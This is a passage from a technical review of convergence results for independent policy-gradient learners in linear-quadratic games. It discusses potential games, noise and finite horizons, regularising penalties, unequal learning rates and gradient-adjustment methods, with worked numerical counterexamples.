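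The proof assumes that the starting state varies in every direction, that R_2 − B_2ᵀPB_2 is positive definite at the equilibrium, and that the equilibrium lies inside the set to which player 2 is restricted. Under these assumptions, the average squared size of player 2's first n steps falls in proportion to 1/n. Near the equilibrium, convergence is linear, meaning the remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at each step. The same rates hold for natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient by the covariance of the visited states, and for a further variant that also uses curvature.

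Bu and colleagues object that the restricted set might contain a gain for player 2 that leaves player 1 unable to stabilise the system. The proof by Zhang and colleagues seems to rule this out. If player 1 uses the equilibrium controller, no policy of player 2 can raise J above its equilibrium value. When player 2's gain is in the restricted set, every deviation of the state adds a positive amount to J. J can therefore stay finite only if the state decays, so the equilibrium controller stabilises the system against every gain in the set.

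In Bu and colleagues' own method, which needs no restricted set, one player leads and the other replies optimally before each of the leader's steps. If the leader uses natural policy gradient with suitable steps, its gradient goes to zero at a sublinear rate, and convergence eventually becomes linear. If the leader also corrects for curvature, convergence is much faster, and the gap to the equilibrium value after each step is at most a constant times the square of the gap before it. Either the controller or the disturbance can lead, depending on which of two curvature conditions holds at the equilibrium. The leader must start from a policy to which the follower has a stabilising best reply. A leading disturbance can start by doing nothing if the controller can stabilise the system alone and the usual regulator conditions hold.

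Neither method is independent learning, because the leader has to wait until the follower has finished. This matters little in robust control, where one engineer simulates both players, but it would seriously restrict the person and the robot carrying their shared load.

Simultaneous learning may work just as well in practice. Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems with three state variables and one action per player, and simultaneous gradient steps reached the equilibrium, even in a case where the equilibrium violated the condition that defines the restricted set. The simulations also never needed to move player 2 back into that set. These results are encouraging, but two systems are weak evidence for a whole class of games. Bu and colleagues say there is no theoretical guarantee when both players greedily follow their own gradients.

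### Potential games

In a potential game, when one player alone changes policy, that player's cost and a shared function Π change by the same amount. Small gradient steps therefore lower Π, so the players can't cycle. A Nash equilibrium can still be a saddle point of Π, but players who leave it move to policies with a lower Π.

But few LQ games have a potential. Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games*, test for a potential by checking whether the game Jacobian is symmetric at every set of gains. They study games with a finite horizon, in which each player learns a separate gain for every time step. With two players and one state variable that both observe, the game has a potential only if, after the first step, both players put the same weights on the state and on each player's effort. Each player must therefore penalize the other's effort as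 much as the other does.

The infinite-horizon game with a = 2 from earlier fails the test, even though its two players have costs of the same form. With two players, a potential exists exactly when the difference between their costs splits into a part that depends only on player 1's gain and a part that depends only on player 2's. In that game

J_1 − J_2 = (k_1² − k_2²) / (1 − c²),

and c depends on both gains, so the difference doesn't split. Each player pays only for its own effort, but how much effort it makes depends on the state, and so on the other player's gain.

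If the players instead commit to a fixed sequence of actions at the start, each player's effort depends only on its own choice. The difference in their effort costs then splits into separate terms for each player, and equal weights on the state are enough for a potential. Hosseinirad and colleagues point out that Zazo and colleagues and Aprem and Roberts wrongly extended this weaker condition to players who react to the state. For those players, the weights on effort can differ only at the first time step, when nobody's gain has affected the state yet and each player's effort still depends only on its own choice.

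The proof covers only systems with one state variable. Hosseinirad and colleagues expect the condition to be about as strict with more state variables, although particular systems might allow slightly different costs.

### When each player sees only its own state

The condition is easier to meet if each player has its own state, which only that player's actions affect, and chooses its actions using only this state, because other players then can't change how much effort it makes. The condition then holds if both players in every pair put the same weights on the terms that combine their states or their actions.

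Consider two vehicles that try to keep a set distance from each other. Each pays for its own energy and for the squared error in the distance. If both put the same weight on that error, then

Π = the weighted squared error + the energy used by both vehicles

is a potential, even if one vehicle's energy costs more than the other's. If one vehicle minds the error twice as much as the other, the weights no longer match. Firms that sell from their own stocks into a shared market form a similar game, since every firm's sales lower the common price in the same way.

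Such a game has at least one Nash equilibrium, at the minimum of Π. Hosseinirad and colleagues also prove that simultaneous gradient steps converge to a stationary point, where every player's gradient is zero. Each player chooses part of its step size freely, but all players share another part, which a search procedure picks so that Π falls enough. No player can run this search from its own cost alone, so the players aren't fully independent. A small enough constant step would probably work too, since Π is a polynomial in the gains, but how small depends on everyone's costs.

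In these games, a stationary point may not be a Nash equilibrium, although it would be if every player saw the whole state. When a vehicle sees only its own position, that position can also indicate where the other vehicle is, for example if the two tend to start on the same side of the road. How to use that information depends on the gains the vehicle applied earlier, so it can't find its best gains by working backwards from the last time step, as an ordinary regulator can.

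The single-agent theorem no longer applies, and a player's cost may have several stationary points in its own gains. An extension of the theorem covers controllers with limited information, but it requires a condition that can fail when players don't remember past states. Hosseinirad and colleagues don't give an example of learners settling at a non-equilibrium point, but they can't rule this out.

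The difficulty disappears if the players' starting states are uncorrelated, because each player's best policy then depends only on its own system and costs. This also removes most of the strategic interaction, since no player needs to respond to the others.

### Nearly symmetric interactions

*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium, at a known rate, for a related class of games. Time is continuous with a finite horizon T, and each player again controls and sees only its own state, which random disturbances may also affect. The players' starting states and disturbances are independent of each other. Player i's action is

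K_i(t) (x_i − μ_i(t)) + G_i(t),

where μ_i(t) is its expected state. The term G_i is a planned course of action, and K_i corrects deviations from the plan.

The players learn simultaneously, each using the gradient of its own cost and its own step sizes. Each player updates G_i with plain gradient steps and K_i with the gradient divided by the variance of its own state, as in natural policy gradient. This variance must be positive, which a varied starting state ensures even without noise.

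Suppose that player i incurs a penalty of ω_ij(x_i − x_j)² for its distance from player j, as in models of how people influence each other's opinions. If ω_ij = ω_ji for every pair, the game has an exact potential. The players then converge linearly to a Nash equilibrium from any bounded starting gains if their steps are small enough.

This stronger result is possible because the potential splits into a part that depends on the corrections K_i, which affect only the variances of the states, and a part that depends on the plans G_i, which affect only their means. Because the states are independent, one player's corrections don't change which corrections are best for another, so each player solves a single-agent problem for K_i. The players interact only through their plans, and the potential is strongly convex in the plans, meaning that it has a single minimum and curves upwards at least at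 a fixed rate in every direction. The feedback loop that creates a saddle in the game with a = 2 is therefore absent.

The guaranteed speed of convergence falls as the horizon T grows. In a two-player game with ω_12 = ω_21 = 1 and no cost at the final time, the step size for the plans must be below 1/(2 + 2T²). For T = 1, a step of 0.2 reduces the squared error in the plans by at least 40 per cent per round. For T = 10, the limit is about 0.005, and the guaranteed reduction is about 1 per cent per round.

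According to the paper, total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of players, N. This seems to hold only if the combined strength of the interactions doesn't grow with N. If every pair of players has weight 1, the bound on the step size shrinks roughly as 1/N, so the guaranteed number of rounds also grows.

With unequal weights the game is an α-potential game. When one player changes its policy, the change in its cost matches the change in a common function up to an error of at most α. The paper measures asymmetry by

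C_Q = max over i of Σ_j |ω_ij − ω_ji|.

If one of two players has a weight of 1 and the other 0.8, C_Q is 0.2. The players still converge linearly, but only to an approximate equilibrium, where any player's maximum gain from changing its policy is proportional to C_Q. Each player must also keep its plan within a fixed bound. The guarantee is weak for long horizons because one of the error bounds in the proof grows exponentially with T.

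The learners may do better than this guarantee. Their gradients for the plans are linear in everyone's plans, so the symmetric-part argument for zero-sum games applies everywhere, not only near the equilibrium. Let Q̂ be the matrix whose (i, j) entry is player i's weight on x_i x_j. If its symmetric part has no negative eigenvalue, small steps take the plans to the exact equilibrium even though the interactions are asymmetric. The corrections also reach their exact equilibrium values, because learning them still splits into separate single-agent problems.

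Equilibrium is a weaker standard in these games than in games where every player sees the whole state. It means only that no player can gain by switching to another policy based solely on their own state. A player who could also observe the others might still do better.

The α-potential approach also works without exact gradients, at least when there are finitely many states and actions. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* covers players who see the state but learn only from the costs they incur. If they hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the average amount a player could gain by deviating falls roughly as T^(−1/4), where T is now the length of learning, down to a level that depends on α and other fixed errors.

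### Identical players coupled through an average

Roudneshin, Arabneydi and Aghdam proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Nonzero-Sum Linear Quadratic Deep Structured Games* (2020) that policy gradient converges in general-sum games when the players interact only through the aggregate state and action, according to Hosseinirad and colleagues.

A simple case shows how this structure can help. Suppose that N identical players each have one state variable, with

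x_i(t+1) = a x_i(t) + u_i(t) + e x̄(t),

where x̄ is the average state and e is the strength of its influence. If they all use the policy u_i = −k(x_i − x̄) − h x̄, the average gets multiplied by a + e − h at every step, and each player's deviation from the average by a − k. The gain h therefore controls only the average and k only the deviations. The players have two numbers to learn, however many of them there are.

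This simplification requires all the players to use the same gains. In the game with a = 2, the players also have identical costs and interact only through the sum of their actions, but the symmetric equilibrium is a saddle. So identical costs and interaction through an average don't guarantee convergence to that equilibrium when each player adjusts its own gain. A shared policy removes the unstable direction, but players who must keep their gains equal aren't independent learners.

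| Class of games | Guarantee | Update scheme | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, near the equilibrium | Convergence to the equilibrium | Simultaneous and independent | Non-degenerate equilibrium and small steps |
| Zero-sum, from further away | Convergence to the equilibrium, at least linear near it | One player finds its best reply before each step of the other | Curvature conditions at the equilibrium and a suitable start |
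| Potential, own state only | Convergence to a stationary point, which may not be an equilibrium | Simultaneous, with a partly shared step size | Equal weights on the terms that combine two players' states or actions |
| Symmetric interactions, own state only | Linear convergence to an equilibrium among own-state policies | Simultaneous and independent | Independent states and a convex potential |
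| Asymmetric interactions, own state only | Linear convergence to an approximate equilibrium | Simultaneous and independent, with bounded plans | Independent states, with an error proportional to the asymmetry |
| Identical players | Convergence of policy gradient | Independent only if the players don't have to share a policy | Interaction only through the aggregate state and action |

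## Do noise, a finite horizon or an added penalty restore convergence?

The guarantees above apply to restricted games. Other results leave the players' costs and influence general but change the conditions of learning by adding noise to the system, limiting how long it runs, or adding a term to each player's cost.

Hambly and colleagues study a game with both noise and a finite horizon. It has N players and lasts T steps, and a random disturbance hits the state at each step. Each player learns a separate gain for every time step, so with two state variables, one action and T = 10, each player learns 20 numbers instead of two. They assume that the game has a unique equilibrium. All players update at the same time by natural policy gradient, with a separate covariance for each time step.

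They prove that if the noise exceeds a certain bound, players who take small enough steps converge linearly to the equilibrium. A player's error is the extra cost it would incur by using its current gains while everyone else used their equilibrium gains. Each player's step reduces this error because of the gradient domination property of the single-agent problem. But the other players aren't at equilibrium yet, which distorts the player's gradient and can increase the error. The bound on the noise ensures that the reduction is larger than this increase. Plain policy gradient also converges, under a stricter bound.

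### What the noise bound requires

The condition is

σ⁵ / ‖Σ\*‖ > 20 (N − 1)² T² d b⁴ (C + ψ)⁴ G² / (q²r²), with G = (g²ᵀ − 1)/(g² − 1).

On the left, σ is the smaller of the mean squares of the noise and of the starting state, each taken in the direction where it varies least, and Σ\* is the sum of the state's covariances over time at equilibrium. On the right, d is the number of state variables, b is the strongest influence that any player's action has on the state, C is the highest equilibrium cost, ψ is the largest initial error, and q and r are the smallest weights on the state and on effort. The constant g, which is above 1 by definition, bounds how fast the state can grow under the gains that occur during learning.

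The bound tightens quickly with the horizon, because G grows exponentially in T. If g is 1.1, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies T²G² by about 240. A constant can replace G if the learners only use policies that shrink the state by a fixed factor at every step. More players also tighten the bound, through (N − 1)² and through g. But in many large populations each player's influence on the state falls as 1/N, so each player's learning hardly changes the others' problems. Then b⁴ falls as 1/N⁴, so the right side falls as 1/N², and a large enough population always satisfies the condition.

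Hambly and colleagues interpret the condition as requiring enough noise. Zaman, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Independent RL for Cooperative-Competitive Agents*, object that more noise also raises the costs on the right side, so it may not help. Multiplying the mean squares of both the noise and the starting state by the same factor s multiplies both sides of the inequality by s⁴, so it doesn't affect whether the inequality holds. If we increase only the noise, σ stops growing once the noise exceeds the starting state, while the costs keep rising.

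The condition really limits how strongly the players interact. A player's cost is at least σ‖P‖, where P is its future-cost matrix at equilibrium, and also at least q‖Σ\*‖. If we put both facts into the bound, the noise cancels and what remains is

r > √(20d) (N − 1) b² ‖P‖.

So the penalty on effort must be large compared with the effect that one player's action has on another player's future cost. Zaman and colleagues prove convergence for a related algorithm under a weaker version of this requirement. Their version has √(2d(N − 1)) in place of √(20d)(N − 1) and does not involve noise.

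Hambly and colleagues' examples of games that satisfy their bound fit this reading. In the two-player example, which lasts two steps, the effort weight is 0.35 while b²‖P‖ is about 0.0003.

### Why the noise drops out

With exact gradients, the noise has no effect at all on how these players learn. Dividing the gradient by the state's covariance leaves the update

K_i(t) ← K_i(t) − 2η [R_iK_i(t) − B_iᵀP_i(t+1)Ā(t)],

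and neither the bracket nor the equation for P_i contains the noise. Two groups of players with the same starting gains and step sizes therefore go through the same sequence of gains, whether the system is noisy or not. If the theorem guarantees convergence at one noise level, the players also converge with no noise.

Noise doesn't remove the saddle in the infinite-horizon game either. Suppose a disturbance of variance w is added to the state at every step of the one-variable game with a = 2, and each player minimizes its average cost per step. That cost is w(q + k_i²)/(1 − c²), which is w times the cost in the noiseless game. The gradients and the game Jacobian are also multiplied by w, so the symmetric equilibrium remains a saddle at every noise level. With several state variables, the noise covariance replaces Σ_0. Whether an equilibrium attracts the players can then depend on how the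 noise is spread across directions, but not on its overall size.

### What a finite horizon changes

Having separate gains for each time step matters because P_i(t+1) depends only on gains used after time t. The gains for the last step therefore don't depend on gains at other steps, and their update is linear. Once those gains settle, the update for the step before becomes linear too, and so on back to the first step.

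For two players with one action each, the update at time t depends on a matrix Φ_t with the rows

(R_1 + B_1ᵀP_1B_1, B_1ᵀP_1B_2) and (B_2ᵀP_2B_1, R_2 + B_2ᵀP_2B_2),

where P_1 and P_2 belong to time t+1. Hambly and colleagues use this matrix for a different purpose, since the equilibrium is unique if every Φ_t is invertible. It also settles the question of convergence. If the eigenvalues of every Φ_t at the equilibrium have positive real parts, exact natural gradient with small enough steps converges from any starting gains. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, almost every start fails.

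In the one-variable game, the eigenvalues of Φ_t are 1 and 1 + P_1 + P_2, which are always positive. A finite horizon with a separate gain for each step therefore removes the saddle at a = 2. If both players put the same weight on the final state, they converge to a symmetric equilibrium, and their gains far from the end of the horizon are close to 0.711. Convergence can be slow because it spreads backwards from the last step. Over a long horizon, the players' gains for the early steps can first move apart, much as they do in the infinite-horizon game, and come back together only after the later gains have settled.

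A finite horizon doesn't help in every game. Take

B_1 = (1, 1), B_2 = (0.5, 1), Q_1 = diag(0.01, 1), Q_2 = diag(1, 0.01), R_1 = 0.01, R_2 = 0.1,

and let the final state have the same weights. For the last step, Φ has rows (1.02, 1.005) and (0.51, 0.36), and its eigenvalues are about 1.48 and −0.10. Even if the game lasts only one step, so that its equilibrium is unique, the players move away from it. Noise makes no difference, and neither does a longer horizon, because the last step doesn't depend on the earlier ones.

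In the method of Zaman and colleagues, players learn the gains for the last time step, fix them, and then move back one step at a time. Within each time step the players learn independently, but they have to follow a common schedule. In a simulation with two time steps and two teams of 1,000 agents, this worked better than learning all the gains at once, which was slow and erratic with estimated gradients. Their condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the game with a = 2, it would require an effort weight of about 1.74, but exact natural gradient converges with the actual weight of 1.

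### The rerun of the counterexample

Hambly and colleagues also tested natural policy gradient on the first game that Mazumdar and colleagues had published as an example of cycling. They kept the published matrices but limited the game to 10 steps. The players started within 0.25 of their equilibrium gains and used a step size of 0.1. Both players' errors fell below 0.5 per cent of their equilibrium costs within 1,000 rounds, for noise variances from 0 to 10.

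This result can't show that noise stops the cycling. The rerun changed the horizon, the number of gains, the update rule and the noise all at once, and the players converged even when the noise was zero. The printed game may not need noise to converge, since by the earlier calculation its equilibrium attracts ordinary gradient play.

Hambly and colleagues report that learning diverged over 10,000 rounds in one of their runs without noise, where the players started within 0.42 of the equilibrium and both used a step size of 0.001. Learning converged when they raised player 2's step size to 0.01, or when the players started within 0.16 of the equilibrium. They take this as evidence that the starting point and step sizes matter, as their theorem suggests.

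A simpler explanation is that the run was too short. For the last time step, Φ has rows (1.02, 1) and (0.147, 0.157), with eigenvalues of about 1.17 and 0.011. The small eigenvalue makes learning very slow in one direction:

| Step sizes | Rounds | Share of the slow error left at the last time step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 10,000 | 80% |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 20,000 | 13% |
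| 0.001 and 0.001 | 100,000 | 10% |

The second row is the run that diverged. After 10,000 small steps, even its last gains had barely improved, and the earlier gains were still responding to the errors in them. The runs in the third and fourth rows, which supposedly cured the divergence, both gave the players much more effective learning time. At the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of Φ_t are positive at the other time steps too, so with exact arithmetic the players would eventually converge from the wider start as well. However, their gains might first move very far from the equilibrium, and could exceed the computer's numerical range before returning.

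### Noise in the system and noise in the estimates

System noise can help players who have to estimate their gradients. In another experiment by Hambly and colleagues, two players learned from 200 simulated runs per round in a game with two state variables and a horizon of five steps. Learning diverged when the noise variance was 0.001 or less. At 0.01 it began to converge but fluctuated widely. At 0.1, which is still too small to satisfy the theorem's bound, both players' errors fell below 5 per cent within 300 rounds.

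With exact gradients, the players in this game would converge at every noise level, because the eigenvalues of Φ_t are positive at each step. The difficulty probably comes from dividing by an estimated covariance. Under the starting gains, the closed-loop matrix has an eigenvalue of about 0.15, so after four steps without noise, the variance of the state in that direction has shrunk by a factor of more than three million. Dividing by this small variance magnifies any error in the estimated gradient. Noise in the system keeps the variance away from zero.

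Plain policy gradient multiplies by the state covariance instead of dividing by it, so its updates become tiny when the state is close to zero. At equilibrium in the published counterexample, the state shrinks by a factor of about 12 at each time step, so without noise the players would hardly learn their gains for the last few time steps.

Noise is useful when it keeps the state moving, which is the same role a varied starting state plays. Hambly and colleagues suggest that players can also create this noise by adding random variation to their actions. Errors in the gradient estimates are a different kind of noise. They make learning harder and don't turn a saddle into an attracting equilibrium.

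### When the finite-horizon equilibrium itself cycles

One could try to find policies for a system that runs indefinitely by learning the equilibrium of a long finite-horizon game and using its early gains. This works for a single agent because those gains approach the infinite-horizon optimum as the horizon grows, whatever the weight on the final state.

In games, the weights on the final state can determine which equilibrium the finite-horizon calculation reaches. Salizzoni and colleagues study the Riccati recursion, which calculates the finite-horizon equilibrium backwards from the last step, as a dynamical system. They prove that its fixed points are exactly the infinite-horizon equilibria with constant gains. A finite game can produce any of these equilibria if the final weights equal that equilibrium's P matrices, but choosing those weights requires knowing the equilibrium in advance.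 In a one-variable example with a = 5, they tried a million combinations of final weights, and each led to one of the two outer equilibria rather than the third, which is a saddle point of the recursion.

The game with a = 2 behaves in the same way. Near the symmetric equilibrium, any difference between the players' P values grows by about 16 per cent with each step back from the end. If player 1's weight on the final state exceeds player 2's by only 0.001, the equilibrium gains about 60 steps before the end are already close to 5/4 for player 1 and 1/4 for player 2. A small difference in the final weights decides which player has the larger cost, as a small lead in the starting gains did before.

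With more state variables, the backward calculation may not settle. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that if it cycles through L sets of matrices, the corresponding gains form a periodic Nash equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game. The players use L sets of gains in rotation, and no player can lower its average cost by deviating. This holds because, when the other players' gains repeat every L steps, each player faces a periodically changing regulator problem that has one best solution. The existence of these cycles is less certain, because the evidence for them is only numerical.

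These gains change from one time step to the next within the game, not from one round of learning to the next. Learning could converge to exactly these gains, and the players' policies would still never become constant over time. A longer horizon wouldn't help, because adding a step only changes where in the cycle the game begins.

This can be dangerous in receding-horizon control, where the players solve a finite game, apply only its first set of gains, and solve the game again from the next state. If the system and the horizon stay the same, they apply the same gains every time. Salizzoni and colleagues show that a full cycle always stabilises the system, but a single set of gains from the cycle may not. In one of their examples, with four players and a cycle of length five, the closed-loop matrix at one step has an eigenvalue of absolute value 3.2. If the chosen horizon began at that step,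 the state would roughly triple every time the players acted.

### Penalties on randomness and effort

Another remedy is to add a penalty to each player's cost. Zaman, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games*, where players randomize their actions. The penalty is τ times the relative entropy of the player's action distribution with respect to a standard normal distribution, a measure of how far the first is from the second. At equilibrium, each player's action is normally distributed around −K_ix.

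The gains K_i are the same as in an ordinary LQ game with R_i + (τ/2)I in place of R_i, so this entropy penalty affects them only by penalizing control effort more heavily. The randomness helps the players explore but doesn't change which gains form an equilibrium.

The finite-horizon equilibrium is unique if

τ > 2(N − 1) b² ‖P‖.

Under a slightly stronger condition, Zaman, Aggarwal and their co-authors also prove linear convergence for an algorithm that works backward from the last time step. At each step, all players repeatedly switch to their best replies before the algorithm moves to the previous one. Each switch shrinks the distance from equilibrium, because a high penalty on effort makes best replies less sensitive to what the others do. If τ is too small, the players can raise it by δ and reach an approximate equilibrium of the game with the original τ, in which nobody can gain more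 than an amount proportional to δ by deviating. The paper contains no simulations. Its result concerns best replies computed from a known model, so it doesn't apply to independent gradient learners.

For gradient play with constant gains over an infinite horizon, penalizing effort can turn a stable equilibrium into a saddle. In the one-variable game with q = 5/16, the symmetric equilibrium attracts the players at a = 1.5, because it becomes a saddle only when a exceeds about 1.70. With an effort weight R in place of 1, the threshold is √(q/R) + √(q/R + 1), which falls as R rises. An entropy penalty with τ = 1.6 raises the effective effort weight to 1.8 and lowers the threshold to exactly 1.5, so any stronger penalty makes the equilibrium a saddle. A heavier penalty makes the players exert less effort, so deviations last longer and each player's gain has more effect on the other's future costs.

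### Pulling the gains towards a reference policy

Li and colleagues use a penalty that avoids this problem. They choose a reference policy Ǩ that stabilises the system, and charge each player for deviating from it:

J_i + ρ E[ Σ_t x(t)ᵀ(K_i − Ǩ_i)ᵀR_i(K_i − Ǩ_i)x(t) ].

Each player still follows the gradient of its own cost, which now includes the penalty. The reference policy need not be an equilibrium.

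The penalty helps by changing the game Jacobian. At Ǩ the penalty is zero, and it stays zero for player 1 when only player 2 moves, so it adds nothing to the interaction between players. It adds only to each player's own curvature, through positive definite diagonal blocks of the form 2ρ Σ_Ǩ⊗R_i. As ρ grows, the equilibrium of the penalised game moves towards Ǩ and these blocks come to dominate the Jacobian. All its eigenvalues then have positive real parts, so the equilibrium is attracting.

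The argument fails if Ǩ doesn't stabilise the system, because Σ_Ǩ is then infinite. This is why the entropy penalty causes trouble. It pulls the gains towards zero, and when a is 1.5, zero gains let the state grow without bound.

The price of stability is bias, since the players now converge to an equilibrium of a different game. Li and colleagues show that the new gains are roughly a weighted average of the old equilibrium and the reference,

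K_i\*/(1 + ρ) + ρǨ_i/(1 + ρ),

with an error that depends on how much the players' future costs and the closed-loop matrix change.

The table shows the trade-off at the symmetric equilibrium of the game with a = 2 as ρ rises. Each player's reference gain is 1, and together these gains bring the state to zero in one step. The eigenvalue is for the direction in which one gain rises as the other falls, and the cost excludes the penalty.

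| ρ | Each player's gain | Eigenvalue | Each player's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.711 | −0.71 | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | −0.11 | 1.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.726 | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.774 | 3.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 22 | 1.20 |

The equilibrium starts to attract the players at a ρ of about 0.12, where the gain has moved by only about 0.01. The weighted average overstates the bias here, predicting a gain of 0.855 at ρ = 1 when the actual gain is 0.774. This move away from the original equilibrium lowers both players' costs, because they were applying too little control there. A reference gain below 0.711 would move them the other way and raise their costs.

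Li and colleagues tested the penalty in the LQ game where they had reproduced the cycling, using a deliberately inaccurate reference. A ρ of 0.001 was enough to stop the cycling, and the players settled close to the true equilibrium. With larger values, they settled closer to the reference.

The figure of 0.001 shouldn't be a rule of thumb. The effort weights in that game are 0.01, so the penalty is only 0.00001 per unit of squared deviation. If such a small penalty makes the equilibrium attracting, it was probably close to attracting already. The game with a = 2 needs a ρ more than a hundred times as large.

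The method also requires coordination. Someone has to find a stabilising reference policy, which takes at least a rough model of the system, and give each player its part. If the reference is already the true equilibrium, the players have nothing left to learn. Li and colleagues suggest reducing ρ during training so that an imperfect reference does less harm. That may work well in practice, but if the game's original equilibrium is a saddle, the players will start to drift away from it again once ρ falls below its threshold.

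### Tests with neural networks

Li and colleagues extended the method to nonlinear games, where a stabilising reference is harder to find. Their algorithm approximates the game at the states the players visit by a short-horizon LQ game, solves it, and uses the first action of the solution as the reference. Each player's policy is a neural network.

They tested it on three cars merging into one lane and on a simplified basketball formation with six players and 24 state variables. Over five random seeds per method, the guided learners reached higher rewards in the same computing time than three standard multi-agent methods, and their results varied less. In the driving task, one car trained by a standard method was still stuck outside the target lane when time ran out. They also tried a penalty that pulled actions towards zero, which reduced the variation between runs in the basketball task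 but slowed learning.

The trained networks chose an action in about 0.002 seconds, while a solver that computed an equilibrium directly took 0.05 seconds in the driving task and 0.64 seconds in the basketball task. These tests support using the method to train faster. They are weaker evidence of convergence to equilibrium, because nobody knows the exact equilibria of these games, and Li and colleagues compared the methods by their rewards and by how the cars and players moved.

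## Can a different learning rule avoid the problem?

Penalties that pull the gains towards a reference policy change what each player minimizes. The players could instead keep their original costs and change how they learn. The simplest change is to let one player learn faster than the other.

### Learning rates and the determinant

Unequal step sizes multiply the rows of the game Jacobian Dω by different positive numbers, so they can't change the sign of its determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose product is positive. If the determinant is negative, at least one eigenvalue is therefore real and negative, and the equilibrium repels the players whatever step sizes they use. This happens at the symmetric equilibrium of the one-variable game with a = 2, where the determinant is about −10.

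In the two cycling games that Mazumdar and colleagues published, the reported eigenvalues multiply to about 0.28 and 0.03. Both determinants are positive, so they don't rule out making the learners converge by giving them unequal learning rates.

A positive determinant doesn't guarantee that adjusting the players' learning speeds will fix the problem, though. In the one-step LQ game from the previous section, each player learns one gain for each of the two state variables. Under natural policy gradient, the gains on one variable don't affect learning on the other. The game Jacobian therefore consists of two copies of a matrix proportional to Φ, which has rows (1.02, 1.005) and (0.51, 0.36). The determinant of Φ is negative, so the determinant of the two copies together is positive. But each copy's determinant stays negative at every ratio of speeds, so the equilibrium always repels.

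In other games unequal rates do work. Suppose player 1 chooses two numbers, x and y, player 2 chooses z, and their costs are

½x² + 2y² + 2xz + 4yz for player 1, and ½z² − 2xz + 4yz for player 2.

The game Jacobian has rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 4, 4) and (−2, 4, 1). Its determinant is 4. Its eigenvalues are about 6.55 and −0.28 ± 0.73i, so players who learn equally fast spiral away from the Nash equilibrium at zero. If player 2's learning rate is less than about 0.52 times player 1's, the equilibrium attracts them.

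A fast player 1 stays close to its best reply, which is x = −2z and y = −z. Player 2's gradient, z − 2x + 4y, is then z, which pushes z back to zero. Making player 2 the fast one doesn't help, because it would stay close to z = 2x − 4y, and player 1's gradients would become 5x − 8y and 8x − 12y, which drive x and y away from zero.

For any two players, write D_11, D_12, D_21 and D_22 for the blocks of Dω. If player 1 is much the faster, a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium attracts them when every eigenvalue of

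D_22 − D_21 D_11⁻¹ D_12

has a positive real part. Mazumdar and colleagues report only the eigenvalues of Dω and not its blocks, so we can't tell whether this would repair their two games.

### What is proved about fast and slow learners

Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, prove convergence with equal and unequal rates, but only for players who start near an equilibrium that already attracts them. With a common rate, they show that the players get from distance r to distance ε within about

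2 (β/α) log(r/ε)

rounds. Here √α is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of Dω near the equilibrium, and √β is the largest factor by which Dω stretches a vector. In the earlier spiral game, β/α is 1 + b². Reducing the distance a thousandfold therefore takes at most about 140 rounds at b = 3 and 1,400 at b = 10.

This bound requires the symmetric part to be positive definite, which is a stronger condition than attraction. At the unequal equilibria of the game with a = 2, the symmetric part has eigenvalues of about 13.8 and −0.5, so the bound doesn't apply there, even though both equilibria attract the players.

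Chasnov and colleagues also suggest that the slower learner has an advantage, because unequal rates bend the path towards points where the slower player's cost is lower. But in the game with a = 2, the slower player ends up with five times the other's cost from some starting gains, so this isn't a general rule.

A sharper result holds for zero-sum games. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, study points where player 1 minimizes its cost assuming player 2 will give its best reply. They prove that such a point, if it meets strict curvature conditions, attracts the players whenever the ratio of player 2's learning speed to player 1's exceeds a finite threshold, which they show how to compute. Any other stationary point repels them once the ratio is large enough. In their experiments, the ratio also strongly affected GANs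 trained on two image datasets.

This doesn't help with the LQ problem. In a zero-sum LQ game, a non-degenerate equilibrium already attracts the players at every ratio of speeds, and the theorem doesn't cover general-sum games.

Players with unequal learning rates still need only their own gradients, so each round of learning remains independent. But someone has to choose who learns faster, and in the three-number game above, the wrong choice leaves the equilibrium repelling.

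### Correcting for the other player's learning

Letcher and colleagues proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which targets the part of the Jacobian that makes the players rotate. Write Dω = S + A, where S is the symmetric part and A = ½(Dω − Dωᵀ) is the antisymmetric part. The players then follow

ω + λAᵀω

instead of ω, for some positive weight λ. In the circling game, where ω = (y, −x), this gives (y + λx, −x + λy). The added terms pull both players inwards, and the circle becomes a spiral into the equilibrium. The matrix I + λAᵀ is always invertible, so the adjusted gradient is zero only where ω is zero. In an LQ game, learning can therefore still stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

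In the three-number game, the adjustment makes the equilibrium attracting at every λ above about 0.11. At λ = 1 the eigenvalues are about 0.47, 5 and 8.5. The adjustment has no effect in the saddle game or at the symmetric equilibrium of the game with a = 2, because the game Jacobian is symmetric in both cases and A is therefore zero. It also cannot make any other equilibrium with a negative determinant attracting, because it multiplies that determinant by the determinant of I + λAᵀ, which is at least 1.

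Player 1's correction is ½λ(D_21ᵀ − D_12)ω_2. To compute it, player 1 needs to know player 2's current gradient and how that gradient responds to player 1's choices. In an LQ game, player 2 must share this information or reveal its cost matrices, so the players are no longer independent learners. Letcher and colleagues tested the method on small GANs, where it did about as well as other recent methods.

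Opponent-learning awareness, proposed by Foerster and colleagues in 2017, goes further. Player 1 predicts player 2's next gradient step and minimizes the cost it expects to have after that step,

f_1(x, y − η ∂f_2/∂y).

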